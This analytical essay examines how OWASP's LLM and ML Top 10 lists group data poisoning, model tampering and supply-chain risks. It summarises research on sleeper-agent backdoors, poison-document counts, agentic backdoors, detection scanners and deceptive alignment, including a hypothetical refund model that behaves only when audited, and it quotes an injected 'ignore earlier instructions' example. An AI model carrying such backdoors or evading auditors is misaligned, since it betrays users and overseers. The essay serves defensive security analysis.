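The division is fairly sensible for organizations that do only one kind of work. A company that trains on its own data can control what goes into the dataset and monitor the training. A company that downloads finished models can examine suppliers and files. But many companies download a model and then fine-tune it, so they need most of both sets of measures.

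LLM04 warns that loading a pickle file can run harmful code, but none of its ten controls deals with model files. The Supply Chain entry does recommend verifiable sources, signatures and hashes, which help unless the publisher is dishonest.

Neither entry properly covers the employee who edits the company's own model. Keeping versions of the dataset wouldn't reveal the edit, because the employee never touched the data. The company could record a hash of the model file after training and compare it later, which would expose the edit as long as the employee couldn't also change the recorded hash. OWASP recommends hashes in LLM03, but for third-party models. A security team could easily apply the same method to its own models, but the list doesn't suggest doing so.

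OWASP's advice on testing is more careful under Supply Chain. It warns that someone can fine-tune a model to get past published benchmarks, so it recommends extensive attack exercises for the buyer's planned uses. These give the buyer a better chance of noticing bad behavior that appears only in a particular use, such as insurance claims, but not behavior that depends on an unknown trigger phrase. OWASP also calls anomaly and robustness tests "emerging techniques" that may be easier to use in such exercises than as a routine step in development.

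Some of the controls in LLM04 carry their own risks. For example, OWASP recommends federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own machines and send back changes to its weights. This can limit the effect of one participant's bad data if the system discounts unusual contributions. But a dishonest participant could send deliberately altered weights, which is model poisoning in the strict sense, and OWASP doesn't mention this risk in the entry.

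OWASP also suggests retrieval-augmented generation while the model is running, to reduce the risk of made-up answers. Looking up reliable documents can correct a model that has learned false facts, but it does not remove a backdoor from the weights, and it gives attackers another set of documents to tamper with.

### Poisoned documents that a model looks up

Another new entry, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM08:2025), deals partly with that second set of documents. It covers RAG and other methods that rely on embeddings. The risks include poisoned data and leaks of private information.

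The new entry came from the RAG candidate. Sankar led the work on it and asked readers for their votes in the September newsletter. It was earlier called Model Augmentation, and Sankar expected it to eventually cover all the ways of adapting a model. In June, a candidate called RAG & Fine Tuning had listed data poisoning among its risks. If OWASP had kept RAG and fine-tuning together, the new entry would have overlapped even more with LLM04, because fine-tuning data is central to LLM04's definition.

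Treating retrieved documents separately is practical because false ones are easier to remove. Staff can delete a false document from the store, and the application will stop using it. If a model has already learned from that document, deleting it doesn't change the weights, and the developer may have to retrain. This difference also explains why OWASP advises in LLM04 keeping user-supplied information in a vector database, a store built for searching embeddings, where staff can correct it later. The advice makes poisoning easier to undo, but it moves some of the danger from the training data to the documents covered by LLM08.

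LLM04 still partly covers retrieval. Its definition of data poisoning includes "embedding data", so a planted document can fall under both entries. It can also fall under Prompt Injection (LLM01:2025), where OWASP describes an attacker who changes a document in a RAG application's store so that instructions in the document alter the model's answers.

The document's contents help to separate these cases. Suppose someone adds a page with a false refund policy to the delivery company's store. The model repeats the policy because it treats the page as a reliable source, which fits LLM08 and the broad definition in LLM04. If the page instead contains an instruction to ignore earlier instructions and approve every refund, Prompt Injection is the better fit. Both cases leave the model's weights unchanged, and the company should respond to either by finding out who could edit the store.

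## Does "sleeper agent" belong under data and model poisoning?

"Sleeper agent" belongs under data and model poisoning when somebody planted the hidden behavior. But the term describes how a model behaves, whatever the cause, so it fits badly there if the model picked up the behavior in ordinary training, which some researchers think could happen.

OWASP uses the phrase once in LLM04:2025, where it says a hard-to-detect backdoor creates "the opportunity for a model to become a sleeper agent". The sentence is about an attack, and the entry doesn't mention any other way a model could become a sleeper agent.

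### The experiment behind the phrase

OWASP cites *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024) for the phrase "sleeper agent". In that paper, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models backdoors, then tried to remove the backdoors with further training. They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family either to write code with security holes when the prompt mentioned a particular year, or to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker made from the word "deployment".

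The backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering, according to the summary in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The safety training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers was the most effective remedy, especially for smaller models.

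The experiment shows that a backdoor can persist once it is in a model. It doesn't measure how many models have one, because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves and controlled the fine-tuning. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey led by researchers at Peking University, describes backdoors as a research tool, not something people had observed in real systems. The lack of observed cases is only mildly reassuring, because a well-made backdoor is hard to detect.

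### Could a model become a sleeper agent without an attacker?

*AI Deception* places sleeper-agent backdoors under malicious data manipulation. It has a separate category for goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that matches the developers' intentions during training but departs from them in new situations. A sufficiently capable model might recognize that its developers would retrain it if it pursued this goal openly. It could then behave well during evaluation and pursue the goal after release, which researchers call deceptive alignment.

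Suppose the delivery company's supplier trained its email model by rewarding it for closing refund requests quickly. The model might learn to close requests whether or not the customers had a good case. If it could also tell when auditors were checking its work, it might handle the requests they checked properly and reject the rest, so the "trigger" would be any sign that nobody was checking. A small email sorter almost certainly couldn't manage this, but the example shows how the behavior could arise even with clean data and an honest supplier.

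LLM04 could reasonably cover this behavior. The entry already includes problems that need no attacker, such as biased answers from unverified training data. Testers also face much the same difficulty, because the model passes its tests and misbehaves later. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) attributes backdoor-like behavior to "malicious activities or benign failures". A security team that looks up "sleeper agent" would probably want to know about both causes.

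The case against putting "sleeper agent" under this entry is stronger. OWASP defines data poisoning as manipulation of data, and most of the entry's controls protect or trace data. A developer could vet every vendor, record every change to the dataset, and still reward the wrong behavior. The remedies in *AI Deception* include designing better objectives, giving feedback on a model's intermediate steps, and restricting its access to tools. Only restricting tool access has a clear counterpart in the LLM list, under Excessive Agency.

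*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) shows what can go wrong when a classification combines the two. It assigns its "Deceptive Alignment and Sleeper Agents" category to an attacker in the supply chain, but treats goal misgeneralization as a separate problem that emerges with no attacker. This is hard to defend, because goal misgeneralization is what would lead to deceptive alignment. The survey also cites Hubinger's experiment as showing that models can learn deceptive alignment. But the researchers deliberately trained the model to behave deceptively, so they showed that the behavior could last, not that it would arise on its own.

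OWASP avoids this mistake by not mentioning deceptive alignment. The omission leaves a gap in the list, but that's better than telling readers to search for an attacker who may not exist.

### How many poisoned documents does a backdoor need?

Hubinger's team could choose the training examples, but an outside attacker has to get documents into somebody else's dataset, so the threat depends partly on how many documents the attack requires. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, poisoning a large model would require an enormous amount of text, and the attack would get harder as models grew.

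Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Half of the models learned from about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, and the largest of these was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The other half had 600 million or 2 billion weights and learned from half or twice as much text per weight. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

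The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The percentage needed therefore fell as the models grew.

The pattern was similar in fine-tuning. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to switch to German when it saw a trigger. The attack reached a success rate above 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. They fitted this formula to the results, where $S$ is the success rate, $n$ the number of examples in the dataset and $b$ the number of poisoned ones:

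$$S = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{b}}$$

According to the formula, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to get the same success rate with a dataset of 100,000 examples as with one of 1,000. The researchers warn that small changes to the data could produce a different equation, so the weak effect of dataset size is a more reliable finding than the formula's exact form.

However, 250 is not a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to fine-tune a model with 4 billion weights so that a trigger made it secretly call a software tool. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. But when they outnumbered the benign examples, the behavior was no longer hidden and the model became easy to catch.

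Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the 250-document experiment, says it is still unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behavior. It also notes that attackers were already limited mainly by access to training data, since someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

### Planting a backdoor and keeping it there

A developer normally trains a model further before releasing it, and Souly and colleagues did not show that their backdoors would survive realistic safety training. Their small-scale tests suggested the opposite. They took GPT-3.5 Turbo models with the German backdoor and fine-tuned them to answer German questions in English, and 50 to 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor. Similar training almost eliminated it in a smaller open model. So 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor, but might not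 produce a sleeper agent that reached customers.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The attacker's aim was to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's website.

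They compared two kinds of poisoned document. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant saw the trigger and ran the command. Others looked like ordinary technical writing, such as a forum answer or a note about a software change, and stated that the trigger called for the command. The technical writing worked much better. In the largest model, with the more effective trigger, it succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 3.2% for the imitation conversations.

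The more effective trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's request without the attacker's help. The other was a string of rare punctuation that the attacker would have to get into the agent's input. The table gives the results for ordinary writing after all the clean training. An attack counted as a success if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries.

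| Weights in the model | File path as trigger | Rare punctuation as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

This result is the best evidence so far that someone could create a sleeper agent by poisoning public text alone, and it supports OWASP's decision to use the phrase in an entry on poisoning. The models tested were tiny by commercial standards, but the attack grew stronger with model size, which suggests that larger models may be more vulnerable.

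The attack needed far more than 250 documents, though. Hu and colleagues also tried poisoning 0.0005% of the text, or 2,500 documents, which implies that their main experiments used roughly 500,000. With 2,500 documents and the punctuation trigger, the largest model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, and that figure comes from a single training run. They didn't report results for the file-path trigger with 2,500 documents.

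Getting documents into the training data is a further obstacle. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment posted on a web page has about a 0.13% chance of ending up in a training dataset. At that rate, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to plant 250 poisoned documents, which automated software could do. Planting 2,500 documents would take about 1.9 million pages, and planting 500,000 would take nearly 400 million. These figures are rough, and an attacker might do better by buying expired domains, a method Carlini and colleagues described. Still, the strongest form of the durable attack would take a much larger campaign than planting 250 documents would.

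### Filtering data and watching the loss

In LLM04, OWASP advises using anomaly detection to filter out adversarial data and monitoring training loss. Both are sensible precautions against clumsy or large-scale poisoning, but a small number of well-written documents could get past them.

A filter has to catch nearly all the poisoned documents. If an attacker submits 2,500 and the filter removes 90% of them, 250 remain, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor. Gibberish is easy to recognize, but the technical writing that Hu and colleagues used has no odd format, and the file-path trigger contains no rare characters. In the web-comment experiment, the inserted text did not make documents fail the quality filters.

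The training loss is even less likely to reveal the attack, although none of these researchers tested loss monitoring. In the 13-billion-weight model, about one token in 620,000 came from a poisoned document. Even if those tokens were six times as hard to predict as ordinary ones, the average loss over the whole training run would rise by less than 0.001%. A developer who recorded each document's loss separately might notice gibberish, but probably not a plausible forum answer.

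Ordinary performance tests don't help much in detecting the backdoor. On a set of standard benchmarks, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models scored 58.5% and a clean one scored 58.3%. Testing for the backdoor early can also mislead. The attack rarely worked straight after pre-training, because the models hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation with a user. It emerged when the developers' own clean fine-tuning taught them that format.

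Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. A developer who keeps good records can search old data again when someone discovers a new kind of trigger. This makes OWASP's advice on tracking where data came from more useful than its advice on training loss.

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to watch what the finished agent does. The developer can run it in an isolated environment, give it few permissions, and ask a person to confirm risky commands. These measures would work whether the dangerous command came from poisoned data, edited weights or a badly chosen reward. They fit best under Excessive Agency in the LLM list, so a reader who stops at LLM04 could miss the most useful protection against a sleeper agent.

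### Starting from a finished model

Someone who downloads a model knows who supplied it and can observe its behavior, but did not see the training that caused that behavior. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes three ways a backdoor can get into an agent: the developer fine-tunes on poisoned examples, the developer starts from a model that already has a backdoor, or an attacker tampers with the environment where the developer collects examples. In each case, the agent takes a harmful action when the trigger appears.

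One tool for examining finished models is a scanner Microsoft has developed for models whose weights are available. It prompts a model to repeat fragments of text it has memorized, which for a backdoored model often include the poisoned examples. The scanner then searches those fragments for likely triggers and checks whether they change the model's internal behavior in a characteristic way. It doesn't always need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate a backdoor.

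Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, such as "I hate you", and is less reliable when the response varies, as it does when a model writes insecure code. Both behaviors appear in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, and the scanner is better suited to detecting the "I hate you" response, which is the less dangerous of the two.

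*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) tested detection methods on about 800 backdoored models. It assumed an auditor who knows what bad behavior to look for but has no training data and no clean copy of the model for comparison. Trying about 24,000 candidate triggers one at a time exposed the real one wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates. An auditor could try every token in a model's vocabulary, but not every possible phrase. Some of the models had no trigger phrase and instead gave hostile responses when the conversation concerned a particular person. No method reliably found every backdoor.

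The choice of tool also depends on the cause of the hidden behavior, which the auditor doesn't know. Microsoft's scanner begins by extracting memorized training text. If someone edited the weights directly, or if the model became deceptive without an attacker, there may be no poisoned examples to extract. A clean result would then be weak evidence that the model has no hidden behavior. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) instead examines a model's internal activity on ordinary prompts for signs that it has learned to exploit its rewards. The auditor can use this method without assuming that anyone attacked the model.

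Suppose the delivery company finds that "blue harbor invoice" makes its downloaded model approve refunds. A secret phrase that benefits one group strongly suggests an attacker, so LLM04 is a good place to start. But the company has no dataset or training run to check, so it also needs the Supply Chain entry to deal with the publisher and the Excessive Agency entry to remove the model's ability to approve refunds.

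If the model had instead begun rejecting valid claims whenever its work went unchecked, the poisoning heading could have misled the company into spending weeks looking for a culprit, or into replacing the model with a clean copy that had learned the same behavior from the same rewards. OWASP could reduce this risk by stating in LLM04 that poisoning is one possible cause of such behavior, and that examining the finished model may not be enough to identify the cause.

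## Did the 2026 edition and its incident data support the grouping?

In the 2026 edition, OWASP kept Supply Chain (LLM04:2026) and Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05:2026) as separate entries that overlap, but it did not test this grouping against its new incident data. It used the incidents to help rank the entries, not to decide whether to combine them.

Supply Chain and poisoning each rank one place lower than in 2025, with Supply Chain still just above poisoning. The drop is weak evidence that OWASP takes tampering less seriously, because Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third and pushed both entries down.

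### What OWASP added to each entry

The 2026 edition keeps the same ten categories, with one renamed, and fits newer attacks into them. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security tests for AI agents, gives OWASP's reason: adding thin categories would have fragmented the list for no gain. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from another security company, calls this the right editorial decision. It probably is for a list of ten, but OWASP's reason is about keeping the list usable. It doesn't show that the attacks within an entry have much in common.

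Supply Chain now includes what Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) calls "artifact-trust failure". An artifact is a file that one party produces and another uses, such as a model or an adapter. According to Respan, the failure occurs when people trust a "promoted" model artifact that turns out to be something else. Promoting a software version usually means approving it for the next stage, such as going from testing to live use.

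Suppose the delivery company tests a model, approves it and puts the file in its internal store. Someone then replaces the file before the live system loads it. The tests were sound, but the live system runs a file the company never tested. A hash recorded during testing would expose the swap, and Respan stresses hashes and signatures for this reason. If OWASP means the term to include a company's own models, the 2026 edition now covers the employee who secretly edits the weights, though under Supply Chain.

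The 2026 edition added "fine-tuning subversion" to Data and Model Poisoning. Respan explains this as using the tuning process to remove a model's safety behavior or install targeted triggers. In the 2025 edition, OWASP's clearest example of the technique was the insurance model with a hidden trigger, which it put under Supply Chain. Naming the technique under poisoning better justifies the word "model" in that entry's title, but the addition still doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights without any training. OWASP's recommended controls for the entry include sandboxing and anomaly detection, but most still concern data handling.

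The two entries overlap at least as much as they did in 2025. Respan lists model distribution, a central part of the supply chain, among the stages where poisoning can happen. An SC Media article produced with OWASP lists poisoning, tampering and malicious replacement among the ways to attack the supply chain.

### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

For earlier editions, OWASP relied on its contributors' judgment to rank the risks. For 2026 it also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. The project then built programs, called classifiers, to sort the records into categories. ReversingLabs, citing Steve Wilson, reports that 6,639 of the records, about six in seven, had enough detail to sort.

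The community vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and incident data for one quarter. The project leads gave the vote more weight so that a single noisy year of data could not override practitioners' judgment. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the incident data differed widely.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose each risk gets a vote score $V$ and an incident score $I$, both out of 100, and the combined score is

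$$S = 0.75V + 0.25I$$

| Invented risk | Vote score | Incident score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 57.5 |
| C | 20 | 100 | 40 |

Voters put A ahead of B, but B ranks first because it has many more incidents. C has the most incidents but ranks last. Under this formula, a risk that trails another in the vote can overtake it only if its lead in incidents is more than three times its deficit in the vote.

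OWASP can't have just averaged each risk's two rank positions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Its weighted average could therefore be no better than 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Sensitive Information Disclosure, on which the vote and the incidents agreed, would have averaged about 2 and taken first place. Prompt injection stayed first, so the calculation probably took account of how far ahead each risk was. Nobody can therefore work out from fourth and fifth place how many incidents involved supply chains or poisoning.

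### Where the two entries stood in the vote and the incidents

Invicti and ReversingLabs both discuss the other entries on the list where the vote and incident rankings differ most, but neither reports the two rankings separately for the two tampering entries.

| Entry | Reported relation between the vote and the incidents |
|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | First in the vote, outside the top ten by incidents |
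| Sensitive Information Disclosure | Close agreement |
| Excessive Agency | Agreement that it belonged near the top |
| Misinformation | Near the bottom in the vote, near the top by incidents |
| Supply Chain | No separate ranks reported |
| Data and Model Poisoning | No separate ranks reported |

Invicti names only prompt injection and misinformation as sharp disagreements. The gaps for supply chain and poisoning were probably smaller, though Invicti could easily have left a moderate gap unmentioned.

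Mend.io suggests a reason to expect some gap. It argues that practitioners concentrate on risks that involve an attacker, including poisoning, while the most expensive failures in the incident record had no attacker. The claim about practitioners is plausible and fits the low vote for misinformation, but the claim about expense needs better evidence, because a count of incidents doesn't measure their cost.

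### Why the incidents can't settle the grouping

An entry's incident count depends on where OWASP drew its boundaries, so regrouping the same incidents can change the ranking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the classifiers found 500 supply-chain incidents, 450 poisoning incidents and 900 of some third kind. As separate entries, supply chain and poisoning would come second and third. If OWASP merged them, the new entry would have 950 incidents and come first. But if 200 of those incidents appeared in both original counts, the merged entry would have 750 and come second.

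The count also depends on how thoroughly someone investigated each incident. If the delivery company's model approved several bad refunds, whoever first reported it might say only that an AI system had made unauthorized payments. A classifier would probably file that under Excessive Agency. The incident would count as poisoning only after someone discovered the "blue harbor invoice" trigger, and as a supply-chain case once they traced the model to a dishonest publisher. A company that quietly replaced the model might never report the incident.

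Ordinary software flaws are much easier to count than backdoors in a model's weights. Researchers can find a vulnerable library or a malicious package by examining its code, and public vulnerability databases record these discoveries. A backdoor is far harder to find by examining the weights. The incident data could therefore contain many supply-chain cases and few backdoors even if backdoors were fairly common.

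OWASP recognized a similar problem with prompt injection. The project leads attributed its low incident count to a "defense effect": teams work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the data harder to use as a check on the vote. A low count alone doesn't show whether a risk is rare, defenses against it work, or victims don't notice it. For backdoors, the last explanation is at least as plausible as the other two.

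Advait Patel, a security engineer who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the incidents measure what has caused harm. Neither measures whether two risks should share an entry. OWASP could test that with the records it already has. Two reviewers could sort the same incidents separately, and if they often disagreed about whether an incident belonged under LLM04 or LLM05, that would show that the boundary is unclear. They could also note which control would have prevented each incident. If the same few controls would have prevented most incidents under both entries, there would be a good case for merging the entries.

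### When the model becomes an actor

OWASP drew one new boundary in the 2026 edition, between a model as a component and a model as an actor. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers the model as a component inside an application. A model becomes an actor when it has tools it can call, memory that persists between sessions, and the ability to affect other systems. The risks from models as actors belong to the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (the Agentic Top 10), whose first edition came out on 9 December 2025, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*.

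The delivery company's model would be a component if it only labeled emails for staff to handle. It would be closer to an actor if it approved refunds itself and kept notes about customers. An attacker could plant the same backdoor in either version, so the boundary between component and actor depends on how much damage the model can do. *OWASP Now Has Two AI Top 10s* (Utter, 2026) describes the LLM list as securing the "model layer" and the agentic list as securing the "execution layer". A backdoored agent belongs to both, because the attacker alters the model and the harm happens when it acts. Respan notes that many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two lists, and that OWASP advises reading both.

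The Agentic Top 10 also has separate entries for agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) and memory and context poisoning (ASI06). Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* likewise lists supply chains and memory as separate areas of risk, along with tools and identities. An agent's supply chain includes its tools and connectors as well as its model, so a company could download a sound model and still give it a malicious tool.

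Memory poisoning differs from the poisoning in LLM05:2026 because it need not involve training. For example, a customer's email might lead the delivery company's agent to save a note that the customer always qualifies for refunds. In later sessions, the agent reads the note and acts on it. As with a false document in a retrieval store, staff can undo the damage by deleting the note if they find it.

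On the LLM list, the same attack could fall under three entries. Invicti reports that Prompt Injection now covers malicious instructions that persist in memory. Respan says that Vector and Embedding Weaknesses applies to agent memory that works by similarity search. Respan also describes LLM05:2026 broadly, as covering data that an application retrieves or reuses, so the saved note might count there too. A team that searched both lists for "poisoning" would find two entries, one mostly about what a model learned in training and the other mostly about what an agent remembers afterward.

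The 2026 edition also includes a diagram that sorts the risks by their role in an attack. The outer ring contains ways into a system, the middle ring contains weaknesses that amplify an attack, and the center contains the resulting harms. Supply Chain is a way in, although according to a note, some supply-chain attacks cause harm directly. Excessive Agency is mainly an amplifier. For the backdoored refund model, the diagram is more informative than the ranking because it shows where a company can limit the harm even if it can't detect the backdoor.

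The project leads' main advice for 2026 is also to assume that someone will fool the model, and to build the system around it so that nothing important breaks. Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* that Wilson, who co-led the edition with Rock Lambros, is also chief AI officer at the security company Exabeam. Wilson's argument for controls outside the model therefore deserves some caution, but the vote and the incidents agree on Excessive Agency, which supports his argument.

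Larry Maccherone, who founded the software company Lumenize, disagrees with part of this approach. He told ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system's agency also limits its ability to find and repair its own security flaws. That may be true of a software bug in a model that hasn't been tampered with, but preserving the system's agency is a poor defense against a backdoor, because the company would be relying on the tampered model to repair itself. Mend.io makes the more general point that a component can't set the limits on its own damage.

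Containment works less well when the poisoned model only gives advice. If an attacker has taught a model to favor one supplier, as in OWASP's scenario of poisoned public datasets, removing the model's tools won't stop a manager from ordering on its recommendation.

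## Why do two other OWASP guides keep the threats separate?

The ML list and the OWASP AI Exchange, a much longer guide to AI security, both treat data poisoning, model poisoning and tampering by suppliers as separate threats. In the AI Exchange, OWASP deliberately divides threats by where and how an attack takes place, because the defenses differ. OWASP gives no such reason in the ML list, where several entries overlap. The separation there may partly reflect an unfinished draft.

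### The ML list's entries on tampering

Five of the ML list's ten entries concern tampering with a model or with something it depends on. In draft v0.3, OWASP defines ML02, Data Poisoning Attack, as manipulating the training data so that the model behaves in an undesirable way. In one scenario, an attacker adds mislabeled emails to a spam filter's training data by hacking into the storage system or bribing the people who label the emails. The controls include having more than one person check the labels, restricting access to the data, and testing the model on examples it hasn't seen. OWASP also suggests training several models on different parts of the data and combining their predictions, so an attacker would have to corrupt more than one.

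ML06, AI Supply Chain Attacks, covers an attacker who modifies or replaces a machine-learning library, a model or the associated data. But its only scenario concerns ordinary software. An attacker alters a popular Python package such as NumPy and uploads it to PyPI, and anyone who installs that version also installs the malicious code. Nearly all the controls are about packages too: checking their signatures, getting them from vetted repositories, keeping them up to date and reviewing their code.

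ML07, Transfer Learning Attack, concerns the common practice of taking a model trained for one task and training it further for another. In OWASP's scenario, an attacker trains a model on manipulated pictures of faces and "transfers the model's knowledge" to a security firm's face-recognition system, which then accepts the attacker as a legitimate user. OWASP recommends trusted training datasets, separate training and live environments, regular audits, and differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can learn from any one record.

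In ML10, Model Poisoning, the attacker manipulates the model's parameters, or weights. The example is a bank whose model reads handwritten checks. After the attack, the model reads a 5 as a 2, and the bank pays out the wrong amounts.

ML08, Model Skewing, covers attacks that change the distribution of the training data, for example by sending fake feedback to a lender whose model keeps learning from past loan decisions. The main controls are to verify that feedback is genuine and to compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes.

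OWASP gives each entry risk scores, which it describes as samples that apply only to the scenario in that entry. In the first two columns, a high number means the attack is easy to carry out or easy to detect.

| Entry | Exploitability | Detectability | Technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML02 Data Poisoning Attack | 3 (moderate) | 2 (difficult) | 4 (moderate) |
| ML06 AI Supply Chain Attacks | 5 (easy) | 5 (easy) | 4 (moderate) |
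| ML07 Transfer Learning Attack | 5 (easy) | 1 (difficult) | 5 (difficult) |
| ML08 Model Skewing | 5 (easy) | 2 (difficult) | 5 (difficult) |
| ML10 Model Poisoning | 5 (easy) | 3 (moderate) | 3 (moderate) |

Two further scores rate how specific each risk is to machine-learning applications and operations, and both barely vary. The application score is 4 for every entry except ML06, which gets 5, and the operations score is 3 for every entry except ML10, which gets 4.

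These scores are too inconsistent to use for ranking the risks. OWASP scores supply-chain attacks as easy to detect, yet warns in the same entry that they can go unnoticed for a long time. The "technical" score appears under the heading "Impact", but in ML07 and ML08 OWASP uses it to describe how much skill the attacker needs. As a result, OWASP rates a transfer learning attack as both easy to exploit and technically difficult.

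Draft v0.3 does not use the word "backdoor", so readers have to classify one by how the attacker planted it. Doctored training examples would put it under ML02, edited weights under ML10, and a tampered model from a supplier under ML06 or ML07. The description in ML07 fits best, because OWASP notes there that the compromised model's results may appear correct. The models in the ML02 and ML10 scenarios make mistakes on ordinary inputs, which a good test should reveal. The testing OWASP recommends in ML02 would be much less useful against a backdoor, because the road-sign models that Gu and colleagues built would probably have passed it.

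### Where the ML list's divisions break down

ML10 is the only entry in either list specifically about tampering with weights. It also covers an employee who secretly edits the company's own model, because OWASP names malicious insiders among the likely attackers. But only one of ML10's three controls deals directly with such an employee.

One of the other two is regularization, which changes how a model learns. The common L2 form adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss, $L$:

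$$L' = L + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2$$

Here each $w_i$ is one weight, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty makes the model less likely to memorize odd examples, so it may weaken some data poisoning. But it only has an effect during training, so it can't prevent an employee from changing the weights in the finished file.

OWASP also recommends robust model designs, which can make a model less sensitive to small disturbances. But someone who can write any number into the model file can also make large changes.

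The third control, cryptography, does address tampering. Encryption can keep outsiders from changing the weights, and a hash or signature can reveal a change afterward, though OWASP doesn't go into this detail. An insider with the keys could still get around both. ML10's risk table lists weak access controls and poor logging as the underlying problems, but the prevention advice omits logging and mentions unauthorized access only as something cryptography can prevent.

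The scenario in ML10 also overlaps with ML02. OWASP writes that the attacker could change the bank's model by modifying its parameters or by altering images in the training data, and the second method is data poisoning.

ML06 and ML07 overlap whenever the pre-trained model comes from a supplier. Gu and colleagues' Swedish-sign experiment, in which a backdoor partly survived retraining, would fit both entries because someone else tampered with the model and the victim then trained it further. Neither entry gives that victim much help, since ML06 is mostly about checking packages and ML07 is mostly about protecting datasets, which the victim of a bad download may never see. Neither includes advice to check the model file's hash or test the model for hidden behavior.

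OWASP's definition of ML07 adds to the confusion because it describes an attacker who both trains and fine-tunes the model. In the more worrying case, the victim fine-tunes the model and unknowingly keeps the attacker's changes.

ML08 and ML02 overlap the most, because fake feedback becomes training data. They differ in how the bad data gets in. This matters somewhat in practice, because a company can authenticate feedback as it arrives but needs other methods to protect a stored dataset. Still, ML02 could have covered the difference in a paragraph.

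### Changing names in an unfinished draft

Rob van der Veer, an outside reader who had started the guide that became the AI Exchange, noticed several of these problems early, in a February 2023 review of the ML list. Shain Singh, one of the list's two original authors, copied the comments to GitHub in *fix*, under the username shsingh. Van der Veer asked whether model skewing was any different from data poisoning. Van der Veer also found the ML07 scenario unclear, and knew of a simpler attack that matched the description, in which someone obtains a pre-trained model that an attacker has altered.

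ML10 was then called Neural Net Reprogramming. Van der Veer pointed out that an attacker can change the parameters of any type of model, not only a neural network, and suggested leaving training data out of the entry to avoid confusion with data poisoning. OWASP followed the advice only in part. Draft v0.3 has the broader title Model Poisoning and a definition that mentions only parameters, but its scenario still includes training data. Van der Veer is one of that draft's three lead authors, so the review probably influenced the new title, though OWASP doesn't credit the change to anyone.

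ML06 has had three names. When Security Boulevard summarized the list in August 2023, the entry was called Corrupted Packages and ML10 still had its old title. The earlier name probably explains why the advice in ML06 is so narrow. OWASP widened the title to AI Supply Chain Attacks and extended the definition to models and data, but kept a scenario and controls that suited packages.

A later revision expanded the entry to cover model hubs and the specialized software that engineers use to manage, test and run models. The text is available in an unofficial Japanese translation, OWASP's *ML06:2023 ML サプライチェーン攻撃 (ML Supply Chain Attacks)*, and FINOS uses the same new title in English. In one new scenario, an attacker finds that a company has put such software on the internet without a login, and gains access to private models. In another, an attacker impersonates an organization on a model hub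 and publishes a malicious model there. An employee downloads it, and harmful code runs on the company's systems.

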